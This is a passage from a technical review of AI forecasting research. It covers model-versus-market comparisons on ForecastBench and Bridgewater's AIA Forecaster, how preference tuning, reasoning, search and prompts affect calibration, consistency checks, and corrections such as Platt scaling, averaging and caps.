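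Several models beat the market price when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly traders react to news, and exclude the last three hours from their main results. Slow access to news cannot fully explain the pattern, however, because the models were given the latest price and could have matched the market by repeating it. They evidently gave it too little weight. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave a near-certain forecast even when the market price implied near-certainty.

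### Copying on ForecastBench

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the price on its market questions. In August 2026, Dominus compared the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market price, using at least 50 resolved questions for each entry. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

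The correction matters because, with 527 entries, a few would appear to beat the market by luck. Of the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, about two would be expected to be significantly better by chance alone, and two were: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it topped the same leaderboard.

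ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but compares their accuracy with that of the price on the due date. Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given, when they were actually compared with the later one. The older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would score 0.0076 worse than the newer price and could be one of the 442. A forecaster with a small but real advantage over the older price could also fail to beat the newer one.

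A second calculation by Dominus avoids this problem. Copying the older price would earn 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below that. ForecastBench's own simple models score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always saying 50%. The price therefore accounts for nearly all of their apparent skill, and they would still score higher if they just copied it.

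In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. This does not prove that the entry copied the market, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the price. Dominus therefore claims only that the forecasts resemble the price.

Vaticinus Research applied the regression test to 370,972 model forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It builds forecasting systems itself, and parts of its analysis are unreliable, so the reliable results have to be separated from the rest.

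The coefficient c was too noisy for comparing individual models. When the questions were split in half and the models were ranked by c on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The models were instead compared by how much the average log score improves when a model's forecast is added to the regression alongside the price. Even a worthless forecast improves the score on the data used for fitting, by about 1/(2N) on average with N questions, so this amount was subtracted.

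The remaining improvement was about 0.001 per forecast. For a Kelly bettor without trading costs, that is worth about as much as a two-percentage-point edge on a 50-cent contract. In one round, fitting the regression on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half also gave a result close to zero. This part of the analysis seems sound, but it covers models with simple prompts, some of which included news, and not systems that do their own research. Research systems from outside teams averaged 0.004, but their advantage disappears when their best round is excluded.

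The comparison with people is much weaker. Vaticinus Research reports an improvement of 0.091 for 23 superforecasters, about 75 times the models' figure. That would be equivalent to an edge of 21 percentage points on every 50-cent contract, which is hard to believe. Each superforecaster answered only about 28 of these questions, too few for the 1/(2N) correction to be reliable.

The analysis also appears to compare the models with the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, which would give the models ten extra days of news. The market price it used has a Brier score of 0.131 on 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round.

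The claim that the models' contribution has declined since 2024 is also doubtful. The corrected figure for 2026 models is below zero. A forecast cannot contain a negative amount of information, so at least part of the decline must come from chance or from the correction.

### Averaging a model with the market

The best evidence that an AI system can add information to a market price comes from *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. In the system it describes, ten agents search for news and forecast independently. A supervising agent then looks into their disagreements, and a formula moves the final probability away from 50%.

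The group tested the system on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. It asked for a forecast on five dates while each market was open, for 1,610 questions in total. The market had a better Brier score than the system (0.111 against 0.126), although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A weighted average of the two, with 67% of the weight on the market price and 33% on the system's forecast, scored better than either, at 0.106.

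As with fractional Kelly stakes, a blend can be more accurate than either of its parts. For a weight w on the model, multiplying out the squares gives

Brier score of the average = w·(model's score) + (1 − w)·(market's score) − w(1 − w)·d

where d is the average squared difference between forecast and price. The last term is the benefit of disagreement, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Some small weight on the model will help whenever d is larger than the gap between the two scores. Here the gap is 0.015, and the published scores imply that d is about 0.044, a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. For a model that copies the price, d is zero and averaging achieves nothing.

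The estimated weight on the system has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, so it appears to be above zero. But the five questions from each market share one outcome, so the interval is too narrow if the calculation treated them as independent. This was also a backtest, and even the few leaks the group found in its search results could make the system appear to add information to the price when it does not.

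On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and averaging their forecasts did not improve on the system alone. *AIA Forecaster* concludes that the market price added no information on those questions. But the price did improve the system's forecasts in a separate comparison, where the system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it. The matching 0.075 suggests that the system had already used the price before the averaging.

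The group also ran a live test in August 2025, in which leaked outcomes were impossible. The system could search for news but not see market prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always saying 50%. The lead with search totals only 0.7 across the 64 questions, so a single bad miss by the market could account for it. The report acknowledges that the sample cannot show which is more accurate. It gives no score for an average of the system's forecast and the market price in this test.

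The live test also compared forecasts with current prices in open markets. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. This measures agreement with the market, not accuracy, so a model that copied the market price would have a difference of zero.

Other attempts to combine models and prices have had mixed results. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word or phrase, and found that combining the price with a model's forecast improved predictions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026) fitted a regression to Polymarket prices and the forecasts of six models, most of them old or small. The regression matched the market's accuracy in some cases on the data used to fit it, but failed on new data. With only 53 markets and a separate weight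 for each model, it could easily fit chance patterns, whereas the Bridgewater average had only one weight to estimate.

### Strong and weak prices

How much we learn from comparing a model's forecasts with market prices depends on how liquid the market is. In a liquid market, where many people trade and large orders barely move the price, anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. Mistakes can last in a thin market because few people are looking for them and there is little money to be made by correcting them.

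Market prices for the 2024 American election were strong in some races and weak in others. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared them with statistical models based on polls. In the seven battleground states, Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.167 and Kalshi 0.182, while *The Economist*'s model scored 0.213 and FiveThirtyEight's 0.230. Results in seven states in one election are far from independent, so this is modest evidence that the markets were better. In 24 individual districts over six days, FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241, and Kalshi had the better score in only four districts. Kalshi's district prices were hardly better than always forecasting 50%, so a language model that beat them would not have shown much skill.

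Halldórsson also found that models came closest to the market where trading was lightest. The median gap in Brier score was at most about 0.005 in low-volume markets and typically above 0.07 in the others. One explanation is that prices are less accurate in low-volume markets, but the gap would also be small if those markets had more obvious outcomes, since the model and market scores would then both be close to zero.

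A model that fails to beat a liquid market may still be useful for questions on which nobody trades, if it can nearly match the market's accuracy without seeing the price. A company that wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time, for example, has no market price to give the model, so the relevant results are those obtained with the price hidden.

Those results depend heavily on research. Without a price, ForecastBench's own simple models were barely better than always forecasting 50%. Bridgewater's system scored 0.085 without the price on 76 questions from the same benchmark, and 0.100 in its small live test. These figures may be too optimistic for a company's internal questions, because events with betting markets usually get news coverage too.

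## Experiments on what makes models over- or underconfident

Bridgewater's system and ForecastBench's simple models use different underlying models, prompts and research, so comparing their scores cannot show which of these affects calibration. Experiments that change one feature at a time can isolate the effect of each, but many of them use questions with known answers or report only an overall score.

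### Training on human preferences

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing the preferred kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Pretraining favours calibration because it minimises the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in the training text a certain question is followed by answer A 70% of the time and by answer B 30% of the time. The model gets its best average score by giving A a probability of 70%. Preference tuning works differently. If people approve of A 70% of the time and of B 30% of the time, a model that produces A with probability x earns an average reward of

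0.7x + 0.3(1 − x)

This is highest when x is 1, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100% even though A is no more likely to be right than before. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect without removing it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described this loss of calibration in 2023. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits OpenAI with first observing it, and measured an expected calibration error of 14% to 20% in several preference-tuned models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) links the problem to mode collapse, in which a model's answers become less varied and its probabilities more extreme.

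In their 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the chat format itself raises models' confidence. Tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. If this carries over to forecasting, asking a model for a "yes" or "no" before asking for its probability could make it overconfident. RLHF can also make a model adjust its confidence to match the user's beliefs.

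Most of this evidence comes from the probabilities models assign to answer tokens on multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to the probabilities they state in forecasts. Giving a model the same forecasting questions before and after preference tuning would test this directly, but outside researchers often have access only to the tuned version.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and users can often choose how long the models spend on this. Nel blamed longer reasoning for poor calibration in KalshiBench. One problem with this explanation is the scoring mix-up described earlier. Another is that the test did not include GPT-5.2 with less reasoning for comparison.

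Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how much a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reason before answering. They gave it 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists rate their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and asked it to guess the ratings. As the reasoning limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average rating went from 6% above the scientists' to 21.3% above. On a second set of statements, about whether substances cause cancer, the gap grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

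This is weak evidence about forecasting. The model was guessing experts' opinions, so the results do not compare probabilities with how often events happen. A limit of 384 tokens also allows only about 300 words of reasoning. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

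Metaculus found the opposite with real forecasts in its spring 2026 tournament. It ran eight models, each at standard and high reasoning effort, and the high-effort version scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question with high effort and 4.6 with standard effort. If effort made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because all the pairs answered the same questions.

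Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 334 Metaculus questions and found no consistent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, ahead of the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 at 0.154. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.195, worse than its non-reasoning V3 at 0.180. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning, and the gap between the DeepSeek models could be due to chance.

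| Study | Same model at different efforts? | News or search? | Answers per question | What it measured | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | No | No | 1 | Calibration | Worse, but unreliable |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Yes | No | 1 | Match with experts' ratings | Worse |
| Metaculus | Yes | Yes | 5, combined | Score based on the log score | Better |
| Lu | No | Yes | 5, combined | Brier score | Mixed |

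The studies differ in three ways that might explain the conflict. The first is access to news. Without it, a model that reasons for longer can only elaborate on what it remembers, which may make it more confident without making it more accurate. But all the models in Lu's study received news articles, and the reasoning models still did not consistently outperform the others.

Combining five answers is a less convincing explanation for why the high-effort version won, because Metaculus did this for both versions of each model. Combining answers could hide some of the overconfidence that extra reasoning causes, but it cannot explain the result by itself.

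The difference in what the studies measured matters most, because a forecaster can become less calibrated and still score better. Suppose a standard bot gives 60% to events that happen 60% of the time and 40% to events that happen 40% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with a log score of 0.673 (lower is better). With more reasoning, it sorts the events into groups that happen 80% and 20% of the time, but gives them 90% and 10%. It is then overconfident by 10 percentage points, but its log score improves to 0.545. On Metaculus's scale, it gains about 13 points per question, nearly twice what GPT-5.1 gained.

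More reasoning probably makes forecasts more accurate when the model also has news, but its effect on calibration is still unknown. A reliability diagram for each version of Metaculus's eight models would help settle the question.

### Search and other tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that web search makes models overconfident, while running code has the opposite effect. They ran a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters in three set-ups: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after extra training in using it. They tested search on general-knowledge questions and code on mathematics problems, and compared the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. The table shows one set of questions for each tool.

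| Questions | Set-up | Correct answers | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | No tool | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| General knowledge | Search, instructions only | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| General knowledge | Search, with training | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| Mathematics | No tool | 63.4% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics | Code, instructions only | 48.6% | 91.3% |
| Mathematics | Code, with training | 77.0% | 89.0% |

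Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy and give the model unwarranted confidence, whereas code either works or visibly fails. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only for general knowledge and code only for mathematics.

Higher confidence in wrong answers also doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, because calibration depends on accuracy too. If the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its overall overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions fell from about 72 points without search to 52 with trained search, because its accuracy rose so much. By the same calculation, instructions to use code increased its overconfidence in mathematics from about 34 points to 43. The study does show that a model with search can be more certain of its remaining mistakes,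 which would be costly for someone betting on its forecasts.

Few studies of forecasting report calibration both with and without search. In Karkar and Chopra's test, news improved GPT-5's Brier score but left its ECE almost unchanged. When Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to search, it matched 88.3% of the IPCC experts' ratings, up from 45.0%. They see this as evidence that information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints its rating directly after each statement, so the model may have found the ratings in its search results.

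Other results cover only accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that search improved the scores of all ten models on economics and sport, but worsened the scores of seven on politics and six on science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when it ran four to seven searches, with a Brier score 11% better than the market's, but its score was 12% worse than the market's when it ran 13 or more. The model may have searched more on harder questions, so this does not show that extra searches do harm.

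In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran DeepSeek R1 with eleven research set-ups, including one with no research. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points per question, but their lead over most of the others, including the bot without research, was within the margin of error. This is surprising given how badly Bridgewater's system did without search, and it suggests that a model needs to use research well to benefit from it.

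### Prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to improve a forecast. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all without search. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and the other 37 added an instruction, such as to think step by step or to imagine a large tip for a good answer.

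In the preregistered main analysis, no prompt was significantly better than the control, and two were significantly worse. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.030, and one called Propose-Evaluate-Select raised it by 0.033. In a simpler analysis, three prompts produced small gains, and two of these told the model to start from how often similar events had happened. That analysis treated the forecasts as independent, although all the prompts were tested on the same questions and models.

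Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy, but their figures also reveal something about calibration. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the miscalibration term in Murphy's identity is zero and the discrimination term equals the variance of the forecasts. This gives

Brier score = f(1 − f) − variance of the forecasts

where f is the share of events that happened. Since f(1 − f) is at most 0.25, a calibrated forecaster's expected score cannot be higher than 0.25 minus the variance. The table compares this limit with each prompt's approximate score, which is the four models' average of 0.216 plus the prompt's estimated effect.

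| Prompt | Standard deviation of forecasts | Highest expected score if calibrated | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| Control | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Base rate first | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.221 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.249 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.246 |

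With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by 0.015, so only the last two prompts clearly exceed the limit. Both made the models overconfident by spreading out their forecasts without making them more informative. Step-by-step reasoning spread the forecasts almost as widely as Propose-Evaluate-Select but did not hurt the score, so bolder forecasts are not necessarily overconfident. The other prompts may still be slightly miscalibrated, since the limit is lower if the share of events that happened was far from half.

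The warning about overconfidence had no visible effect. Forecasts were on average 13.7 points away from 50% with the warning and 13.4 in the control. KalshiBench also told its models to be calibrated, without much success.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt was significantly better in the main analysis, and one written by superforecasters was worse by 0.023. These models are now old, but Metaculus reports that prompts matter even less for stronger models.

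An unusual prompt can make forecasts less accurate. Lu asked models to write a scene, set on the day a question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. With this prompt, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 and GPT-4.1's from 0.154 to 0.184, although one of the Qwen models did slightly better. Lu had written in the prompt that the forecasters were never wrong, because in some earlier scenes they had regretted a mistaken forecast. This may have encouraged extreme probabilities.

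### Contradictions between related forecasts

Researchers can find some errors before any outcome is known by asking a model related questions. If it gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 35% chance of winning by at least 5%, the forecasts can't both be right, because every win by 5% is also a win by 1%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes such contradictions as typical of language models, which usually answer each question separately.

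*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten consistency checks. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. Others require two wordings of the same question to get the same probability, or P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

To measure the size of a contradiction, they treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a bettor could be certain to win. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance and "not A" a 60% chance. A bettor who sells one contract on each collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 10 cents. Paleka and colleagues instead assume an automated market maker that changes its prices as the bettor trades. If x is the probability of A and y the probability of "not A", the largest guaranteed profit is

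−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

For probabilities of 50% and 60%, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the profit is about 0.01, or one cent. The bettor earns it by pushing the price of A down to about 45% and the price of "not A" down to about 55%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points away from 100%, but they allow a profit of nearly six cents.

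Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It also failed more than half the time when the two questions differed only in wording.

Newer models seem to do better on simple consistency checks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5's probabilities that an event would and would not happen summed to almost exactly 1. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses a harder check that brings in a second event. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing the Senate, an 80% chance of becoming law if it passes and no chance if it fails, its overall chance of becoming law must be 40%. Two of the seven models tested were within about two percentage points of consistency on average. Some of the others had contradictions that remained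 when the questions were reworded, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, although a model that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites and is useless. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, failures on the check of P(A and B) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the simplest check is a poor guide to accuracy. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which looks for guaranteed profits across whole sets of stock-market forecasts, also finds that more consistent models are more accurate.

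This may only mean that stronger models are better at both avoiding contradictions and forecasting accurately. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Pairs of opposite questions can also show whether a model is biased towards "yes". Exactly one question in each pair resolves yes, so a calibrated model's forecasts must average 50% over the pairs. The forecasts in the example above average 55%, which is five points too high however the questions resolve.

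People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias. Not all language models share this tendency. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards answering "no" in English across thousands of rephrased questions about legal texts. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more negative answers when they had to choose yes or no than when they could use a continuous scale. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

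These studies did not include questions about future events. In forecasting, a model can answer "no" to many questions without being biased. When most questions resolve no, as in KalshiBench, a model with no other information should answer "no" every time.

In one test in *Predictive Credit* (2026), models forecasting the results of experiments leaned clearly toward predicting improvement. Of the 111 forecasts that gave a direction, 109 predicted an improvement. These 111 forecasts were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement.

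### Round numbers and narrow ranges

Models' preference for round numbers has little effect on most scores. Rounding a forecast to the nearest 5% moves it by at most 2.5 points and adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. Rounding matters more for bets on rare events. A bettor who pays 5 cents for a $1 contract with a 1% chance of paying out loses 80% of the stake on average. When Schoenegger and colleagues warned models against round numbers, the Brier score worsened by 0.011, which may have been chance.

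Questions that ask for a quantity, such as next month's petrol price, show overconfidence more directly. A model can give a range that it is 90% sure contains the answer, and if the model is calibrated, about 90% of its ranges will. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested models that could search for information, and all of them fell short of 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

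If the errors are normally distributed, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 31% wider. But widening a range helps only if it then contains a result it would otherwise have missed. In *Predictive Credit*, ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained only 46% to 54% in one set of experiments. In another, the average width of the ranges for a model's accuracy doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but the share containing the result rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. With normally distributed errors, doubling every range would have raised that share to about 90%, so most of the extra width must have gone to ranges that already contained the result or still missed it.

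## Ways of correcting a model's probabilities, and how well they have worked

If a model's errors follow a pattern, its developer can correct the probabilities afterwards with a formula, average several forecasts, or limit how extreme a forecast may be. A developer with access to the model can also train it to give better probabilities.

### Recalibration

The usual formula, called Platt scaling, works on the log-odds introduced earlier, here written logit p instead of L(p). If p is the model's forecast and p′ the corrected one,

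logit p′ = a + b·logit p

The developer finds a and b with a logistic regression of past outcomes on the model's past forecasts. The table shows the effect of two values of b when a is zero.

| Model's forecast | Corrected with b = 0.6 | Corrected with b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 75% | 66% | 87% |
| 90% | 79% | 97.8% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.96% |

A value of b below 1 moves forecasts towards 50% to correct overconfidence, while a value above 1 moves them away from 50% (extremising) to correct underconfidence. The constant a raises or lowers all the forecasts to correct a lean towards "yes" or "no". If b is positive, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can remove miscalibration but cannot improve the ranking.

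Correcting the scale of a model's probabilities can matter a lot. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Under one definition of completion, 94.1% of the test trials were completed, and a constant forecast had a Brier score of 0.057 (lower is better). None of the models beat it with their original probabilities, but all four did after Platt scaling, scoring from 0.041 to 0.055. The models could evidently tell riskier trials from safer ones, but their probabilities were on the wrong scale.

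A developer without past results has to guess b. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tried b = 1.73 on the theory that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for an event and its opposite also contradicted each other more, with the average squared error up by 61%. For example, if a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the formula leaves the first unchanged and raises the second to 67%, so the total rises from 110% to 117%.

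The past results also need to come from the model being corrected. Suppose a developer fits b = 0.6 to an overconfident model and then switches to a well-calibrated one. The correction would lower the new model's correct 90% forecasts to 79%, adding 0.012 to their expected Brier score. Chance errors in the fit matter less. If a calibrated model has answered 170 yes-or-no questions, half at 80% and half at 20%, the fitted b will typically differ from the correct value of 1 by about 0.14. A b of 0.86 would lower an 80% forecast only to 77%.

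A model may lean towards "yes" on one kind of question and "no" on another, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses a version of the formula with a separate offset for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources, and a penalty that keeps the offsets small. The paper notes that its results for Platt scaling may be optimistic, because the data used to fit the correction could include other forecasts for the question being tested.

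*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* argues that corrections to human forecasts should also depend on the direction and size of the forecasters' bias. It extends recalibration from yes-or-no forecasts to whole probability distributions, using one adjustable number, and illustrates the method with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

Metaculus used Platt scaling in the test on its early-2025 bots mentioned earlier. The scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005 and 0.00005, respectively), though Metaculus describes them as small.

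Metaculus's summary of the test does not give a or b, and the improvement alone cannot show whether the bots had been overconfident or underconfident. If an event has a 77% chance, correcting a forecast of either 90% or 64% to 77% would improve the score by about 0.017.

Bot-makers at the time seem to have disagreed about whether their forecasts were too extreme. In *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, one team called "haircutting" forecasts underrated, which suggests that it thought they were. Another bot-maker thought that more extreme forecasts tended to score a little better, and suspected that calibrating newer models by hand could make them worse.

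### Averaging and extremising

Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs from one forecast to the next. Suppose n equally good forecasts each miss the true probability by an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is then

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the correlation between the models' errors is r = 0.6, averaging two forecasts cuts the error variance by 20%, averaging four cuts it by 30%, and averaging ten cuts it by 36%. Adding more forecasts cannot cut it by more than 40%, because averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

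The bot teams in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, described earlier, show a similar pattern, in which adding a second bot produced most of the gain. The team of four did best, but Metaculus could not distinguish its performance from that of the other teams of two to ten bots. Larger teams did progressively worse, up to around 50 bots, where performance levelled off. The formula does not predict this decline because it assumes that all the forecasts are equally good, while Metaculus added bots in order from best record to worst.

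The average of well-calibrated forecasts can be underconfident, because each forecast may rest on different evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a different piece of evidence that justifies 80%. Each piece multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The average is still 80%. But if both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would be correct.

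The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasts share. In this example, b should be 2 if the evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical. Several runs of one model on the same search results use nearly identical evidence, so there is little reason to extremise their average unless the model is underconfident.

The base rate also matters. When two forecasters have independent evidence, the correct combined log-odds are the sum of their log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. If two forecasters start from 33% and each raises the probability to 40%, the combined forecast should be about 47%. Extremising their average with a = 0 and b = 1.73 would instead lower it to 33%, as if neither had found any evidence.

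Some developers average log-odds instead of probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. For example, forecasts of 50% and 99% average to 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 91%. The higher figure is better if the second forecaster has found decisive evidence and worse if it has misread the question.

### Caps on extreme forecasts

A cap on forecasts limits the points lost to a confident mistake. Suppose a bot gives 99.9% to an event that does not happen. Under Metaculus's log score, which is multiplied by 100 and where higher is better, the bot gets 100 × ln 0.001 = −691. With forecasts capped at 97%, it would have got 100 × ln 0.03 = −351. The difference of 340 points is nearly three times the bot team's total deficit against the Pros in spring 2026, which was 124 points over 99 questions.

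When the event does happen, the 97% cap lowers the score of a 99.9% forecast by 100 × ln(0.999/0.97), or 2.9 points. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score only if more than about one in 116 of its 99.9% forecasts are wrong. If the forecasts are well calibrated, only one in 1,000 is wrong, and the cap lowers the score by an average of 2.6 points per forecast. Caps matter much less under the Brier score, where this one reduces the penalty for a wrong 99.9% forecast only from 0.998 to 0.941.

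Unlike Platt scaling, a cap does not require a fitted slope, but it treats all extreme forecasts alike, whether the event is almost certain or the bot has misunderstood the question.

In Metaculus's results for the second quarter of 2025, TomL2bot, which used a cap, came eighth of 96, while Metaculus's own bot with the same Gemini model came 18th. But TomL2bot also averaged several forecasts and used a different prompt, and the margins of error on the two bots' average scores overlapped, so the result does not show how much the cap helped.

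### What bot-makers report

Metaculus surveys developers after its tournaments and compares their methods with their scores. The results for caps and averaging have changed between surveys. In the autumn 2025 survey, caps had the strongest correlation with score of any method among prize winners (r = 0.48, p = 0.005), but in spring 2026 the correlation was −0.03.

In the second quarter of 2025, bots that used averaging scored 1,799 points more on average than those that did not, in a survey that only 19 developers answered. In spring 2026, the correlation between averaging and score was −0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

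Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* used the spring 2026 survey to test 33 features of the bots and their development. Four had p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest of the four was the use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (r = 0.42). Extremising had a negative correlation (r = −0.30, p = 0.055).

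The survey was too small to rule out modest benefits. With 41 bots, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.31 to have a p-value below 0.05, even before the correction. Prize winners had to respond, so they made up 62% of the developers in the analysis, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners. Metaculus notes that a useful method will show a low correlation if many developers implement it badly.

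The developers' accounts help explain the mixed results. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collects comments from 37 of them, many of whom could not run controlled tests. One tried extremising and removed it because it seemed unhelpful. Another gave up both extremising and hedging, and a third reported that calibrating the model's answers had worked. One recommended capping how extreme forecasts could be, while another had allowed forecasts as extreme as 0.1% and 99.9% and noticed little difference.

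Another developer's bot fell from 20th place in the autumn to about 63rd in the spring after the developer added several features, including log-odds averaging, extremising and blending with Metaculus users' forecasts. The developer suspected that the last two had introduced related biases. But the new version also skipped questions when it had too little research, which probably lost it points.

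A developer who switched a bot to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the season found the model overconfident, but FutureSearch's audit had described an agent using the same model as too cautious. If the developer was right, a correction fitted to the bot's earlier model might have been wrong after the switch.

One team built a correction into the forecasting process by giving the model a base rate before any news and limiting how far its forecast could move from that rate. The team considered this its most useful change. Unlike an ordinary cap, the limit depends on the question, so the model can still forecast 98% when such events nearly always happen.

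### Training on outcomes

Training can improve a model's forecasts as well as rescale its probabilities. The model forecasts a resolved question without seeing the outcome, and a program then calculates a reward from the forecast and the outcome. If the reward is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative Brier score, −(p − o)², the average reward is highest when the model gives the true probability. Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

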